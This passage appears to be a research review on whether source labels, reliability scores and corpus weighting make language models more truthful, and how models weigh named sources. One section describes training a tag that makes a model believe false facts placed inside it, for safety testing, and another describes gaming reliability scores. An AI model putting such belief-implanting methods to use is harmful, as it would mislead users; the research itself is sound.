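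This gain appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. The model then averaged 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for standard training. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. The researchers also trained a model with MeCo and found no improvement over standard training, perhaps because they used a different corpus and different test software.

Experiments with artificial languages suggest why longer prompts matter. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated text from 32 grammars. Each grammar combined five choices, each between two sets of rules, and a label could reveal none, one, three or all five of the choices. For models trained with labels, half of the training sequences had one. The test was to continue an unlabeled sequence correctly.

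| Opening tokens in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels for three choices | Labels for all five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

Given openings of only five tokens, the models trained on the fuller labels almost always failed. Probes showed that these models represented the grammar poorly after short openings. Apparently they had relied on the labels instead of learning to identify a grammar from its first few tokens. With longer openings, the models trained with labels for three choices did slightly better than those trained without labels.

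All the models had about the same average loss on unlabeled text, so this measure did not reveal the problem. On labeled test text, the models trained with labels had a much lower loss than the others.

Questions to a chatbot are often short and don't name a source. If real corpora behave like these grammars, labels could make a model worse at inferring from a short question what kind of text it is continuing. According to the persona hypothesis, models are truthful partly because they make such inferences, so labels might weaken the signal they are meant to strengthen. Mixing in unlabeled text may not prevent this, since half of the text in the grammar experiments had no labels.

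### Labels that carry a score

If documents are labelled with their web addresses, a model can apply what it learns about a site's reliability only to other documents from the same site. This helps little with the many sites that have few pages. A label such as "reliability: 87" could let the model apply what it learns from some accurate sites to others that have nothing else in common with them, and a developer could estimate the number using truth discovery.

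In two studies of a similar label, a score for educational value, the label sped up training only when the score was more finely graded. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used a classifier's rating of how educational each page was, rounded to a whole number, and found no speed-up. In a later study, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) multiplied the same ratings by ten before rounding. The model then needed 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of standard training, about the same saving as with web addresses.

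The corpus contained only pages whose scores rounded to 3, 4 or 5, so the coarse label had three values. The finer scores gave the model more information about each page. But they measured how suitable a page was for teaching, not whether its facts were right, so a clear lesson with a wrong date could still score highly.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also put labels at the end of documents, where the model had to predict them from the text. Here the coarse score saved about 20% of the training tokens, while the fine score did not help. The researchers suggest that predicting the exact score took up too much of the model's learning.

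A reliability score at the end of a document would require the model to judge the document from its content. That might build an internal signal more directly than a label at the start, which the model can just read. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found some evidence that labels affect what models represent. They trained small neural networks as probes on their models' activations, and the probes predicted a document's educational rating better for models trained with addresses or fine-grained scores than for the standard model. The link between labels and internal signals is stronger here than in the experiment with random tags, but only for educational value.

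### Were the models more truthful?

Most of these pretraining studies did not measure truthfulness. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information the models stored, and Higuchi and colleagues measured loss and grammar. Both studies led by Fan used nine general benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense reasoning and language. Gao and colleagues' ten benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions.

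| Model size and corpus | TruthfulQA, standard training | TruthfulQA, MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0% | 39.5% |

DCLM, RefinedWeb and C4 are collections of filtered web pages. MeCo improved the score on all three for models with 1.6 billion parameters but lowered it at every other size tested. Each figure comes from a single training run and at most 1,000 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. The 7.5-point gain on C4 is too large to attribute to the particular sample of questions, but nobody tried C4 at another size.

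Even a clear gain on TruthfulQA would be hard to interpret. As the standard 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on more of DCLM, its average over all ten benchmarks rose from 48.7% to 55.7%, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% to 35.2%, as would be expected if it was learning misconceptions along with everything else. The model trained with addresses until the end scored 41.0% on TruthfulQA, higher than any figure in the table, but its average over all ten benchmarks was well below that of the standard model trained on the same corpus. It was tested without addresses, so its TruthfulQA score may have been high only because it was less able to reproduce its training text, including the misconceptions.

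Prompting with the invented address "factcheckfun.com" raised the TruthfulQA score of the MeCo model, which was trained with source labels, from 38.5% to 40.1%. It also raised the score of the standard model, which was trained without labels, from 35.2% to 37.1%. Since the standard model gained at least as much, the labels don't explain the improvement from the prompt.

### Training a model to cite its sources

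Labels could also help people check a model's answers. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to name the document from which it had learned a fact. They added an identifier to each of 100,000 documents and continued training an existing model on these documents. They then used some of the documents to train the model to answer questions and cite an identifier, and tested it on the rest.

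The documents listed facts about invented people, such as where Lora Johnston worked. Each identifier combined the first three letters of several surnames, so "bro-goo-aus-joh" marked a document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. Many people shared a surname, and facts about one person were usually spread over several documents, so the surname in a question was not enough to identify the right document.

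The model learned to cite reasonably well, with little loss in its ability to predict text. This required training on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. The researchers also had to stop the model from using text from other documents in the same training sequence, because otherwise it linked identifiers to facts from neighboring documents.

A person or program could use such citations to look up how accurate an answer's source is. But the training does not make the model prefer accurate sources. Each fact appeared in only one document, so the experiment can't show which source a model would cite, or which answer it would give, when documents disagree.

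### Tags that make a model accept a statement

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a tag with a much stronger effect on belief. It was meant to produce models that act on false information, for use in safety tests. Language models wrote about 10,000 false facts (for example, that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared) and many documents that treated each one as true. During training, Qwen3-8B saw a false fact inside a tag and learned to predict a document that agreed with it. Some of the tagged facts were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

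The researchers then put new false facts in the tag and asked questions about them. They counted the model as believing a fact if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. The original model did so 9% of the time. After training on 100 facts, the rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. The questions were simple, and the test facts were produced in the same way as the training facts.

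The researchers also translated the model's activations into words while it answered. When the tag contained a false fact, the original model's activations often translated into words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts. The tag seems to have changed both the model's answer and how it processed the statement.

The tag worked because the text that followed always agreed with the statement inside it, whether or not the statement was true. A developer could train a tag for accurate sources in the same way, but would first have to know which sources were accurate.

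When a user twice insisted that a fact was wrong, the model stopped accepting it more often than models trained only on documents about that fact. Without the tag, the model was no more likely than the original model to accept the false facts. The tag controlled which statements the model accepted in a given prompt, but the model's stored knowledge stayed largely the same.

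## Weighting or filtering a corpus by source reliability

When documents are only labeled by source, any preference for accurate sources has to emerge during training. A developer who has an estimate of each source's accuracy can instead impose that preference by changing how much each document counts.

The full procedure begins like Knowledge-Based Trust, by extracting claims and estimating each source's accuracy. The developer can then drop documents from sources that score badly, sample documents from good sources more often, or keep every document and multiply its loss by a weight that depends on the source. The developer can also have a language model rewrite documents to remove claims that are probably false.

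Dropping a document is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and showing it three times has roughly the same effect as tripling its loss. The same calculation therefore covers dropping, repeating and reweighting documents. Rewriting is different because it can change a single claim and leave the rest of the document as it was.

### What a loss weight does

Suppose that several documents answer the same question, and that nothing before the answer distinguishes one document from another. If document $i$ gives the answer $a_i$ and has weight $w_i$, training minimizes

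$$L = -\sum_i w_i \ln p(a_i) = -\sum_a W_a \ln p(a)$$

where $W_a$ is the total weight of the documents that give answer $a$. Dividing by the total weight turns this into the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with shares of weight in place of shares of documents. The minimum is therefore at

$$p(a) = \frac{W_a}{\sum_b W_b}$$

so the best prediction for an answer is its share of the total weight. Equal weights give frequency matching again.

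In the example of 70 false pages and 30 true ones, suppose each true page has weight $w$ and each false page has weight 1. The true answer's probability exceeds 0.5 when $w$ is above about 2.3, and reaches 0.9 at $w = 21$. But this assumes that the weights separate true pages from false ones perfectly, and source weights rarely do. When six of the 30 reference works had the false answer, giving reference works five times the weight raised the true answer's probability only from 0.30 to 0.57. No weight could raise it above 0.80, the share of reference works that were right.

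True pages need less weight when the false pages disagree with one another, as in Krestnikov's corpora with random errors, because each false answer then has only a small share of the total.

Weights also have no effect when the text so far reveals the source. With $c$ for that text and $s$ for a source, the weighted prediction is

$$P_w(a \mid c) = \frac{\sum_s w_s\, P(s \mid c)\, P(a \mid s, c)}{\sum_s w_s\, P(s \mid c)}$$

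Reweighting sources doesn't change the model's answer to a question that could only have come from one source, because that source's weight cancels. If a question is unmistakably in forum style, the model still gives the true answer a probability of 0.09, as the forums do, however little weight they have in training. If the style makes a forum only 90% likely, giving reference works five times the weight raises the probability of the true answer from 0.16 to 0.34.

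### Why truth discovery reaches a different answer

In the earlier example of Obama's nationality, four pages supported "American" and two opposed it. Each page had an accuracy of 0.6, and there were ten possible false values. Truth discovery gave "American" a probability of 0.995, but a model trained on the same six pages would give it 4/6, or 0.667. Weighting the pages by source accuracy cannot change that, because all six would get the same weight.

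The difference arises because truth discovery multiplies evidence, while training averages it. In truth discovery, each independent page multiplies the odds of its answer by 15, so only the difference between the number of pages supporting each answer matters. Four pages against two and 40 against 38 both give odds of 225 to 1. A trained model's probabilities depend on the ratio instead, so it would give the leading answer a probability of 0.667 in the first case and 0.513 in the second. The model's caution can be appropriate, because some of the 78 pages in the second case have probably copied from others, and odds of 225 to 1 would then be far too confident.

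When sources differ in accuracy, the result also depends on how the developer turns accuracy into a weight. Suppose one source with 0.999 accuracy contradicts three sources with 0.6 accuracy each, again with ten possible false values.

| Method | Support from the one source | Support from the three | Probability of the one source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth discovery (ACCU) | 9.21 | 8.12 | 0.75 |
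| Training, weight = ACCU's log-odds vote | 9.21 | 8.12 | 0.53 |
| Training, weight = accuracy | 0.999 | 1.8 | 0.36 |

Using accuracy itself as the weight lets the three weaker sources win. With log-odds weights, the model's most probable answer is always the one ACCU would choose, as long as every weight is positive and training reaches its minimum, but the model assigns that answer a lower probability than ACCU does.

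As in ACCU, though, the right weights depend on the number of possible false values. One document may contain a birthplace, a date and a yes-or-no claim, each with a different number of possible false values, so no single weight for the document is right for all three.

To bring the trained model close to 0.995 in the Obama example, a developer would have to give the four American pages about 100 times the weight of the other two, or delete the two Kenyan statements. Both methods use truth discovery's score for the claim instead of its scores for the sources. A source score slightly changes the balance on every question the source addresses, including claims that no software extracted. A claim score can settle a question, but only if the software extracted the claim and matched it with competing claims. Errors in claim scores are also riskier, since deleting a true minority claim removes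 evidence needed for a later correction.

### Reliability scores for web text

Extracting claims from a whole corpus takes a lot of computation, so recent systems mostly predict a reliability rating from a page's text or links. For *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to score web text from 0.1 to 1.0. The labels for its 140,000 training texts started from Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard ratings of the outlets that published them.

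Most of these labels were above 0.8. To get lower ones, the researchers damaged some of the texts and multiplied their labels by an estimate of how much information survived. The label for an undamaged article was just its outlet's reputation. The multiplier was 0.40 for replacing words with their opposites, 0.50 for altering numbers, 0.62 for cutting words down to their stems, and 0.85 for misspelling common words. The last two don't make any fact false, so the model learned to lower its score for bad writing as well as for bad information.

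On 500 recent news articles, the model's average error was 0.10. If the articles' labels were like those of the undamaged training texts, a model that always answered 0.9 would have done about as well. But the researchers found that the model generalized to outlets it had not seen in training, as it would have to when used on a corpus.

*CrediBench* works with whole domains and is closer to the scale of a pretraining corpus. Its monthly snapshots of Common Crawl contain 45 to 51 million domains, but only 11,520 have expert ratings, about one in 4,000. The best model predicted held-out ratings with an average error of 0.107 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.167 for always predicting the average rating.

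A second model sorted domains into credible and unreliable with 85% accuracy. But about 98% of its labels came from data made to detect phishing, in which fake sites steal passwords, and a site that is honest about who runs it can still be wrong about vaccines. A model trained only on misinformation labels and tested on every kind of domain was right 47% of the time, worse than always giving the same answer. CrediBench's developers also say they do not intend the dataset for training language models.

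Unrated sites are hard to score from their names. GPT-5-mini, given only domain names, had an average error of 0.162 and declined to rate about a fifth of them. In an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 gave migrationcenter.co.uk a medium rating because the name suggested expertise in immigration, but Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site low.

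Merging existing lists covers more sources, and Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* puts ratings from many organizations on one scale. Some lists are only useful for removing sources. *CRED-1*, for example, contains only domains with known problems, so a domain's absence from it doesn't show that the domain is reliable.

### What quality filters select

Developers already score almost every document in a corpus, but for quality instead of accuracy. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method since 2024. A large language model rates the educational value of a sample of pages, a small classifier learns to imitate the ratings, and the developer keeps the pages the classifier scores above a threshold. Common Crawl has added quality and topic annotations to its data (*Announcing GneissWeb Annotations*, 2025).

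Idahl and colleagues replaced the single score with 18 properties, including writing quality, commercial bias and depth of reasoning, but not factual accuracy. They did show that scoring documents one by one is computationally feasible. Their largest model annotated about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours on 3,936 GPUs, or roughly 14,000 GPU hours. Bai and colleagues needed nearly four times as many GPU hours to extract triples from 3% of one corpus's web pages.

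*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested whether quality scores carry some information about accuracy, as they might if careful writers also check their facts. The paper used a copy of the filter used for GPT-3, which selects text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. It scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly.

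Newer filters also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Between 5% and 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from failing the usual threshold to passing it, and any false claims on those pages would have passed too.

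### Training runs that come close

No one appears to have published a pretraining run that weighted documents by estimated factual accuracy and then tested whether the model became more truthful. In the closest work, *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated documents on 14 criteria, including one they called accuracy. For each criterion, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on the 30 billion tokens that scored best.

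The model trained on text rated highly for accuracy averaged 47.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for a model trained on the same amount of random text and 46.8% for one trained on 50% more random text. But selecting text for consistent style gave 48.7%, and none of the ten benchmarks tests truthfulness. The accuracy rating also seems to measure something other than factual truth, since the opening of F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel *This Side of Paradise*, about the fictional Amory Blaine, received 5 out of 5.

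Other work changes a different part of the procedure. *PretrainRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to target factual errors in pretraining. *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts* (2024) discusses fine-tuning methods that multiply each example's loss by a faithfulness score. A summary is faithful in this sense if it agrees with the document it summarizes, even if the document is wrong.

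The best evidence about filtering individual claims also comes from fine-tuning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests two filters on three chatbots with about seven billion parameters each. The researchers split training texts into single claims, removed those that failed the filter, and joined the rest back together. One filter kept claims that a Wikipedia article supported, and the other kept claims that a probe on the model's own activations classified as true. The table shows how many of the claims in Mistral-7B's biographies of new people were correct.

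| Fine-tuning text | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 54.9% |
| The model's own biographies, claims removed at random | 53.4% |
| The model's own biographies, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| The model's own biographies, filtered by the probe | 76.6% |

Wikipedia was the most reliable source, but its text was far from the best for fine-tuning. It contains many facts that the model did not already know, and the researchers point to earlier evidence that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can encourage a model to invent things. Removing claims at random worked almost as well as using Wikipedia, so much of the improvement came from writing less. The original model made 63 claims per biography, and the fine-tuned ones made 10 to 13. The probe still did much better than random removal, which suggests that an internal truth signal can help to choose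 training data, although the researchers needed outside labels to fit the probe. These results don't show what happens in pretraining, where a model has to learn the facts in the first place.

### Text written from trusted passages

Rewriting can replace the whole corpus. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. For each passage, one model wrote about 100 varied questions, and another wrote reasoning and answers based on the passage and a related passage. Nobody checked the passages individually, so an error in one could appear in about 100 different forms.

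The researchers tested the models by asking what they knew about 500 subjects from those articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 split each reply into individual claims and compared them with the article. Precision is the share of correct claims among those the article could confirm or contradict. The two larger models in the table are mixture-of-experts models that use only about a billion of their parameters for each token.

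| Model | Training tokens | Precision | Confirmed share of all facts stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| SYNTH, 0.6 billion | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| SYNTH, 13 billion | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |

The smaller SYNTH model was clearly more precise than the model it was compared with, after far less training. The larger one was about as precise as OLMoE but stated more facts supported by the article. However, the test subjects came from the articles SYNTH is based on. On 600 other Wikipedia subjects, the larger SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, up from 20%, and its precision fell to 62%. OLMoE, which was trained on web text, declined only 7% of the time and kept a precision of 81%.

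Source reliability may not explain much of the gain either. The researchers trained an otherwise identical model on English Wikipedia and then taught it to answer questions. It scored at least 16 points lower than the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and at least 11 points lower on open-ended ones. Both corpora derive from Wikipedia, so the advantage must come mainly from the selection of articles and the way SYNTH presents them. Presentation affected even the TruthfulQA score, which fell by 9.1 points when the researchers removed the written reasoning from SYNTH but kept every question and answer.

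### What selection costs

Dropping documents does the most harm on subjects that few documents cover. Suppose the only page about a village comes from an unrated site. Giving the page a weight of 0.1 doesn't change the ideal prediction, because the page is still the only source on its subject, but it cuts the training signal to a tenth, so the model may never learn the facts. Dropping the page removes those facts from the corpus. *CrediBench* discards domains with few links before scoring, and these are likely to include many small and local sites.

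Existing filters already narrow a corpus. Filtering for educational value favors history and science over business, entertainment and travel, according to Idahl and colleagues, and the best-known filters work only in English. *AboutMe* (2024) suggests that quality filters may mainly favor text whose subjects closely match those of their reference texts. When Gururangan and colleagues scored articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, those from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. A reliability score could have the same bias if the raters mostly know large national outlets.

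A site's average accuracy can also mislead in fields outside its specialty. For example, a site that makes 900 claims about baseball, 95% of them right, and 100 about medicine, 30% of them right, has an overall accuracy of 0.885. With ten possible false values, ACCU would give each medical claim a vote of 4.3, three times the vote it would get if ACCU used only the site's accuracy on medicine.

Filtering out falsehoods has a drawback, because a model must learn what people wrongly believe in order to recognize and correct it. A page that debunks a myth has to repeat it, and careless extraction software would count the myth against the page. Ravfogel and colleagues' small model never developed the separation between true and false when every training sequence was true. SYNTH's developers wrote about a fifth of their examples to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained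 only on confident answers learns to answer everything. Rewriting "vaccines cause autism" as "some people believe that vaccines cause autism" would keep the information without endorsing the claim.

As with search rankings, some publishers will try to earn high scores once the scores affect what models learn. A publisher could copy 990 correct facts and add ten false claims. With an accuracy of 0.99 and ten possible false values, each false claim would carry a vote of 6.9, more than the combined vote of two independent sources with an accuracy of 0.6. Text scorers are easier to fool, since a rewriting prompt was enough to get pages past the filters that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested. A developer could limit the damage by capping the weight of any one source, but the cap would also limit how much a few accurate sources could count against a common error.

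## How trained models use the names of sources

Weighting a corpus requires an estimate of how reliable each source is. A trained model may already contain such estimates, because its corpus includes text about newspapers, journals and forums as well as text from them. The estimates would be useful only if they were roughly right and the model applied them when sources disagreed.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models for both. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news outlet had given a certain answer, and asked for its answer again. The outlet's supposed answer was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so most of the claims were false.

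The 132 outlets were real, and their reliability scores combined ratings from several organizations. The researchers picked equal numbers of more and less reliable outlets at each of three levels of popularity. The test measures whether models follow the rule that an answer should change more when the source is more reliable. In a survey of American chatbot users, average agreement with this rule was about 8 on a 9-point scale. Paying attention to reputation would not have made a model more accurate in this test, because the researchers assigned claims to outlets without regard to reliability.

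Write $P_1$ for the model's first answer, $P_2$ for its second, $C$ for the outlet's claim and $T$ for the truth. The size of the change is $\Delta = |P_1 - P_2|$. Source discernment is the rank correlation between $\Delta$ and the outlet's reliability score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between $\Delta$ and

$$I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

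which is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the first answer. Suppose a model says that Africa has 50 countries, when it has 54. A claim of 54 has an $I$ of 4 and should change the answer, while a claim of 27 has an $I$ of −23 and should not.

Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. In comparisons of trials with the same question and multiplier, models changed their answer more for the more reliable outlet only 51 to 52% of the time. Ties counted as half, and models kept their first answer in about 48% of trials, which pulls this figure towards 50%. Answer changes correlated slightly more with an outlet's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03).

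One possible explanation is that a model treats "this outlet said so" as hearsay from the user. To test this, the researchers told two of the models that the outlet's claim came from the models' own web search, but this made no detectable difference.

### Rating a source and using the rating

A model could score low because it misjudges outlets or because it doesn't use its judgements. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1, then change its answer a lot if the outlet was highly reliable and very little if it was unreliable.

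| What the researchers compared under this prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's ratings and the external scores | 0.41 |
| Changes in answers and the external scores | 0.089 |
| Changes in answers and the model's own ratings | 0.46 |

The ratings were moderately accurate, and the models' answers followed them to some extent. But if an outlet's name affected answers only through the model's rating, the middle figure should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, and it was less than half that.

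The order of the prompt may explain part of the shortfall. The prompt presented the claim before the model rated the outlet, so an implausible claim could have led the model both to rate the outlet low and to keep its first answer. That would raise the 0.46 even if the model used no knowledge about the outlet.

Ashkinaze and colleagues treat the gap between 0.46 and 1 as a failure to apply the ratings. But even a model that applied its ratings perfectly would score below 1, because the size of a change also depends on the quantity in question. A move from 10 to 20 counts as smaller than a move from 1,000 to 1,100, whichever outlet prompted it. The results show both misjudged outlets and unused ratings, but they don't show how much each contributes.

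Newer models improved at telling helpful claims from harmful ones but not at judging sources. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a claim is plausible, but judging an outlet requires specific knowledge that training may not supply. Source discernment had improved slightly from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so later models may do better.

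### Flaws that models notice but do not act on

More recent models show a similar gap when the warning sign is in the evidence itself. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one scenario, the dissenting source cited a survey of 2,400 customers with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. With about 75% of customers staying, a sample that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide.

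When the researchers showed the six models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, each model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, the models mostly did not act on the flaw. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (adopting the dissenter's figure), Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 when the dissenter's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid.

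Those two scores combine three scenarios, and in one of them the models rarely spotted the flaw even in isolation. But the models' written reasoning about the customer survey shows the same problem. Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in 15% of cases and still endorsed the source in 65% of those.

Pradhan and Goley also fitted linear probes to the activations of two open models. When the models read a single claim, probes fitted to one subject could separate valid from impossible statistics in another, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. In the conversation, the scores were close to chance, at 0.52 and 0.56. Truth signals found in single statements, as most of those described earlier were, may therefore be missing when a model combines several sources.

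Giving the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for helped only partly. It lowered Opus 4.5's score for impossible statistics by 0.39, but also lowered its score for valid ones by 0.18. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism, though the larger drop for impossible statistics suggests that Opus 4.5 was somewhat selective. Two other models showed a similar difference, but the remaining three did not.

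A simpler instruction is to ignore unreliable documents altogether. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy texts. Each document came with a matching web address or was marked as unattributed. The subjects were invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data.

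In each of the test's three tasks, the prompt warns the model to disregard untrustworthy documents. In the first, only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable document contradicts the unreliable one. In the third, the model writes a summary from both documents and should leave out claims from the unreliable one. The table gives error rates with fan fiction as the unreliable source and Britannica as the reliable one.

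| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradicted by Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They nearly always chose Britannica over fan fiction when the two conflicted, so they were able to take the source into account. But with no better source available, o3 repeated the fan fiction almost every time. Part of this failure may come from a tendency to avoid answering "I don't know" rather than from treating the document as reliable.

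All the models could identify which sources were more trustworthy when asked directly. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro first described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but later included a grant program that only the fan fiction mentioned. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that this kind of error was common. The model identified an unreliable document early in its reasoning, then gradually stopped taking that warning into account.

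### Stable preferences of unknown origin

Source names had a much larger effect when models had to choose between articles. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used two tests to compare how 12 models judge sources. In the direct test for news, models saw the names of two outlets from a set of 20 and chose the one with higher journalistic standards. In the indirect test, they saw two articles with the same content in different words, each under an outlet's name, and chose which one to publish.

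The researchers calculated the share of comparisons that each outlet won. The standard deviation of these shares would be 0 if a model had no preferences, and about 30 percentage points if it ranked the 20 outlets in a strict order. GPT-4.1-Mini's was 29 points in the direct test and 18 in the indirect one, so the names still affected its choices when the articles were equivalent. The larger models ranked outlets in similar orders, while the smallest had weak preferences.

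The researchers also used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names between articles changed which articles they chose. Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about the outlets had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

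A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the near-zero source discernment that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. A model asked to judge the journalistic standards of two equivalent articles has reason to use the outlets' reputations, because it has little other evidence. A model that has just answered a factual question can compare the outlet's claim with its own answer.

Some preferences were sensible. When models chose papers for a seminar, they picked the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical topics but only 19% for computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano favored Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its full name, but in only 53% of those that used its social media handle, @apfactcheck.

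Khan and colleagues did not check whether the favored outlets were more accurate. A stable ranking could reflect the outlets' fame, their political leaning or texts about journalism as easily as a record of correct claims. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests how models respond to conflicting evidence in fictional scenarios, and similarly warns against treating sensitivity to such cues as a measure of factual correctness.

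To find where the preferences came from, Khan and colleagues searched ten pretraining corpora for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. This rules out only the simplest explanation, that appearing with the phrase more often raises an outlet's rank, because the counts don't separate praise from criticism.

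Post-training can also change the preferences. Two of the models were built on the same version of Llama, but one was further trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the indirect news test, the model with this extra training had a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 19 for the other.

Experiments that name sources in a prompt cannot show how reliability affected what the model learned in pretraining. A model might favor the BBC over a gossip site in a prompt, yet have learned as much from each page of the gossip site as from each page of the BBC's. A model could learn more from a reliable source, as in the experiment with randomly tagged definitions, but detecting this would require questions that name no source.

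### Repetition against reputation

Real outlets bring their politics and fame into a test, so Schuster and colleagues invented theirs. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers first recorded its probabilities with no sources, then attributed each table to an invented source. If $C$ is the prompt without sources and $C'$ the prompt with them, the preference for the source of version A is

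$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

Subtracting the first probability removes any tendency to favor a version for other reasons. The models generally favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Of the 13 models, 11 favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All of them also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

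The researchers then tested one government source against a social media version with extra support, and measured how much the support changed the models' preferences.

| Support for the social media version | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 |

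Showing one user's table twice was enough to reverse the preference for the government, and it had nearly the same effect as adding a second user with a separate table. Repetition therefore mattered much more than the number of sources. By contrast, the truth discovery method ACCU counts a second independent source as a full vote but adds no evidence when the same source repeats a statement.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition usually did not restore the original order. The models' answers to direct questions did not always match their behavior either. When asked which of two sources was more credible, the models favored the same source as in their behavior, but more strongly, in 139 of 195 comparisons. In 38, they favored the other source.

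Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to respond to a prompt with a repeated table as the original model responded without the repetition. If $f_t$ is the original model, $f_s$ the copy, $U$ a prompt that shows each table once and $R$ the same prompt with one table repeated, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big)$$

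where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second removes the effect of repetition.

The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. In a comparison between a government source and a table with no source, repetition changed the original model's preference by 45.9 points. After fine-tuning, with a prompt to consider credibility, repetition changed it by 9.6 points, 79% less. The preference for the government source without repetition fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the model kept 73% of it.

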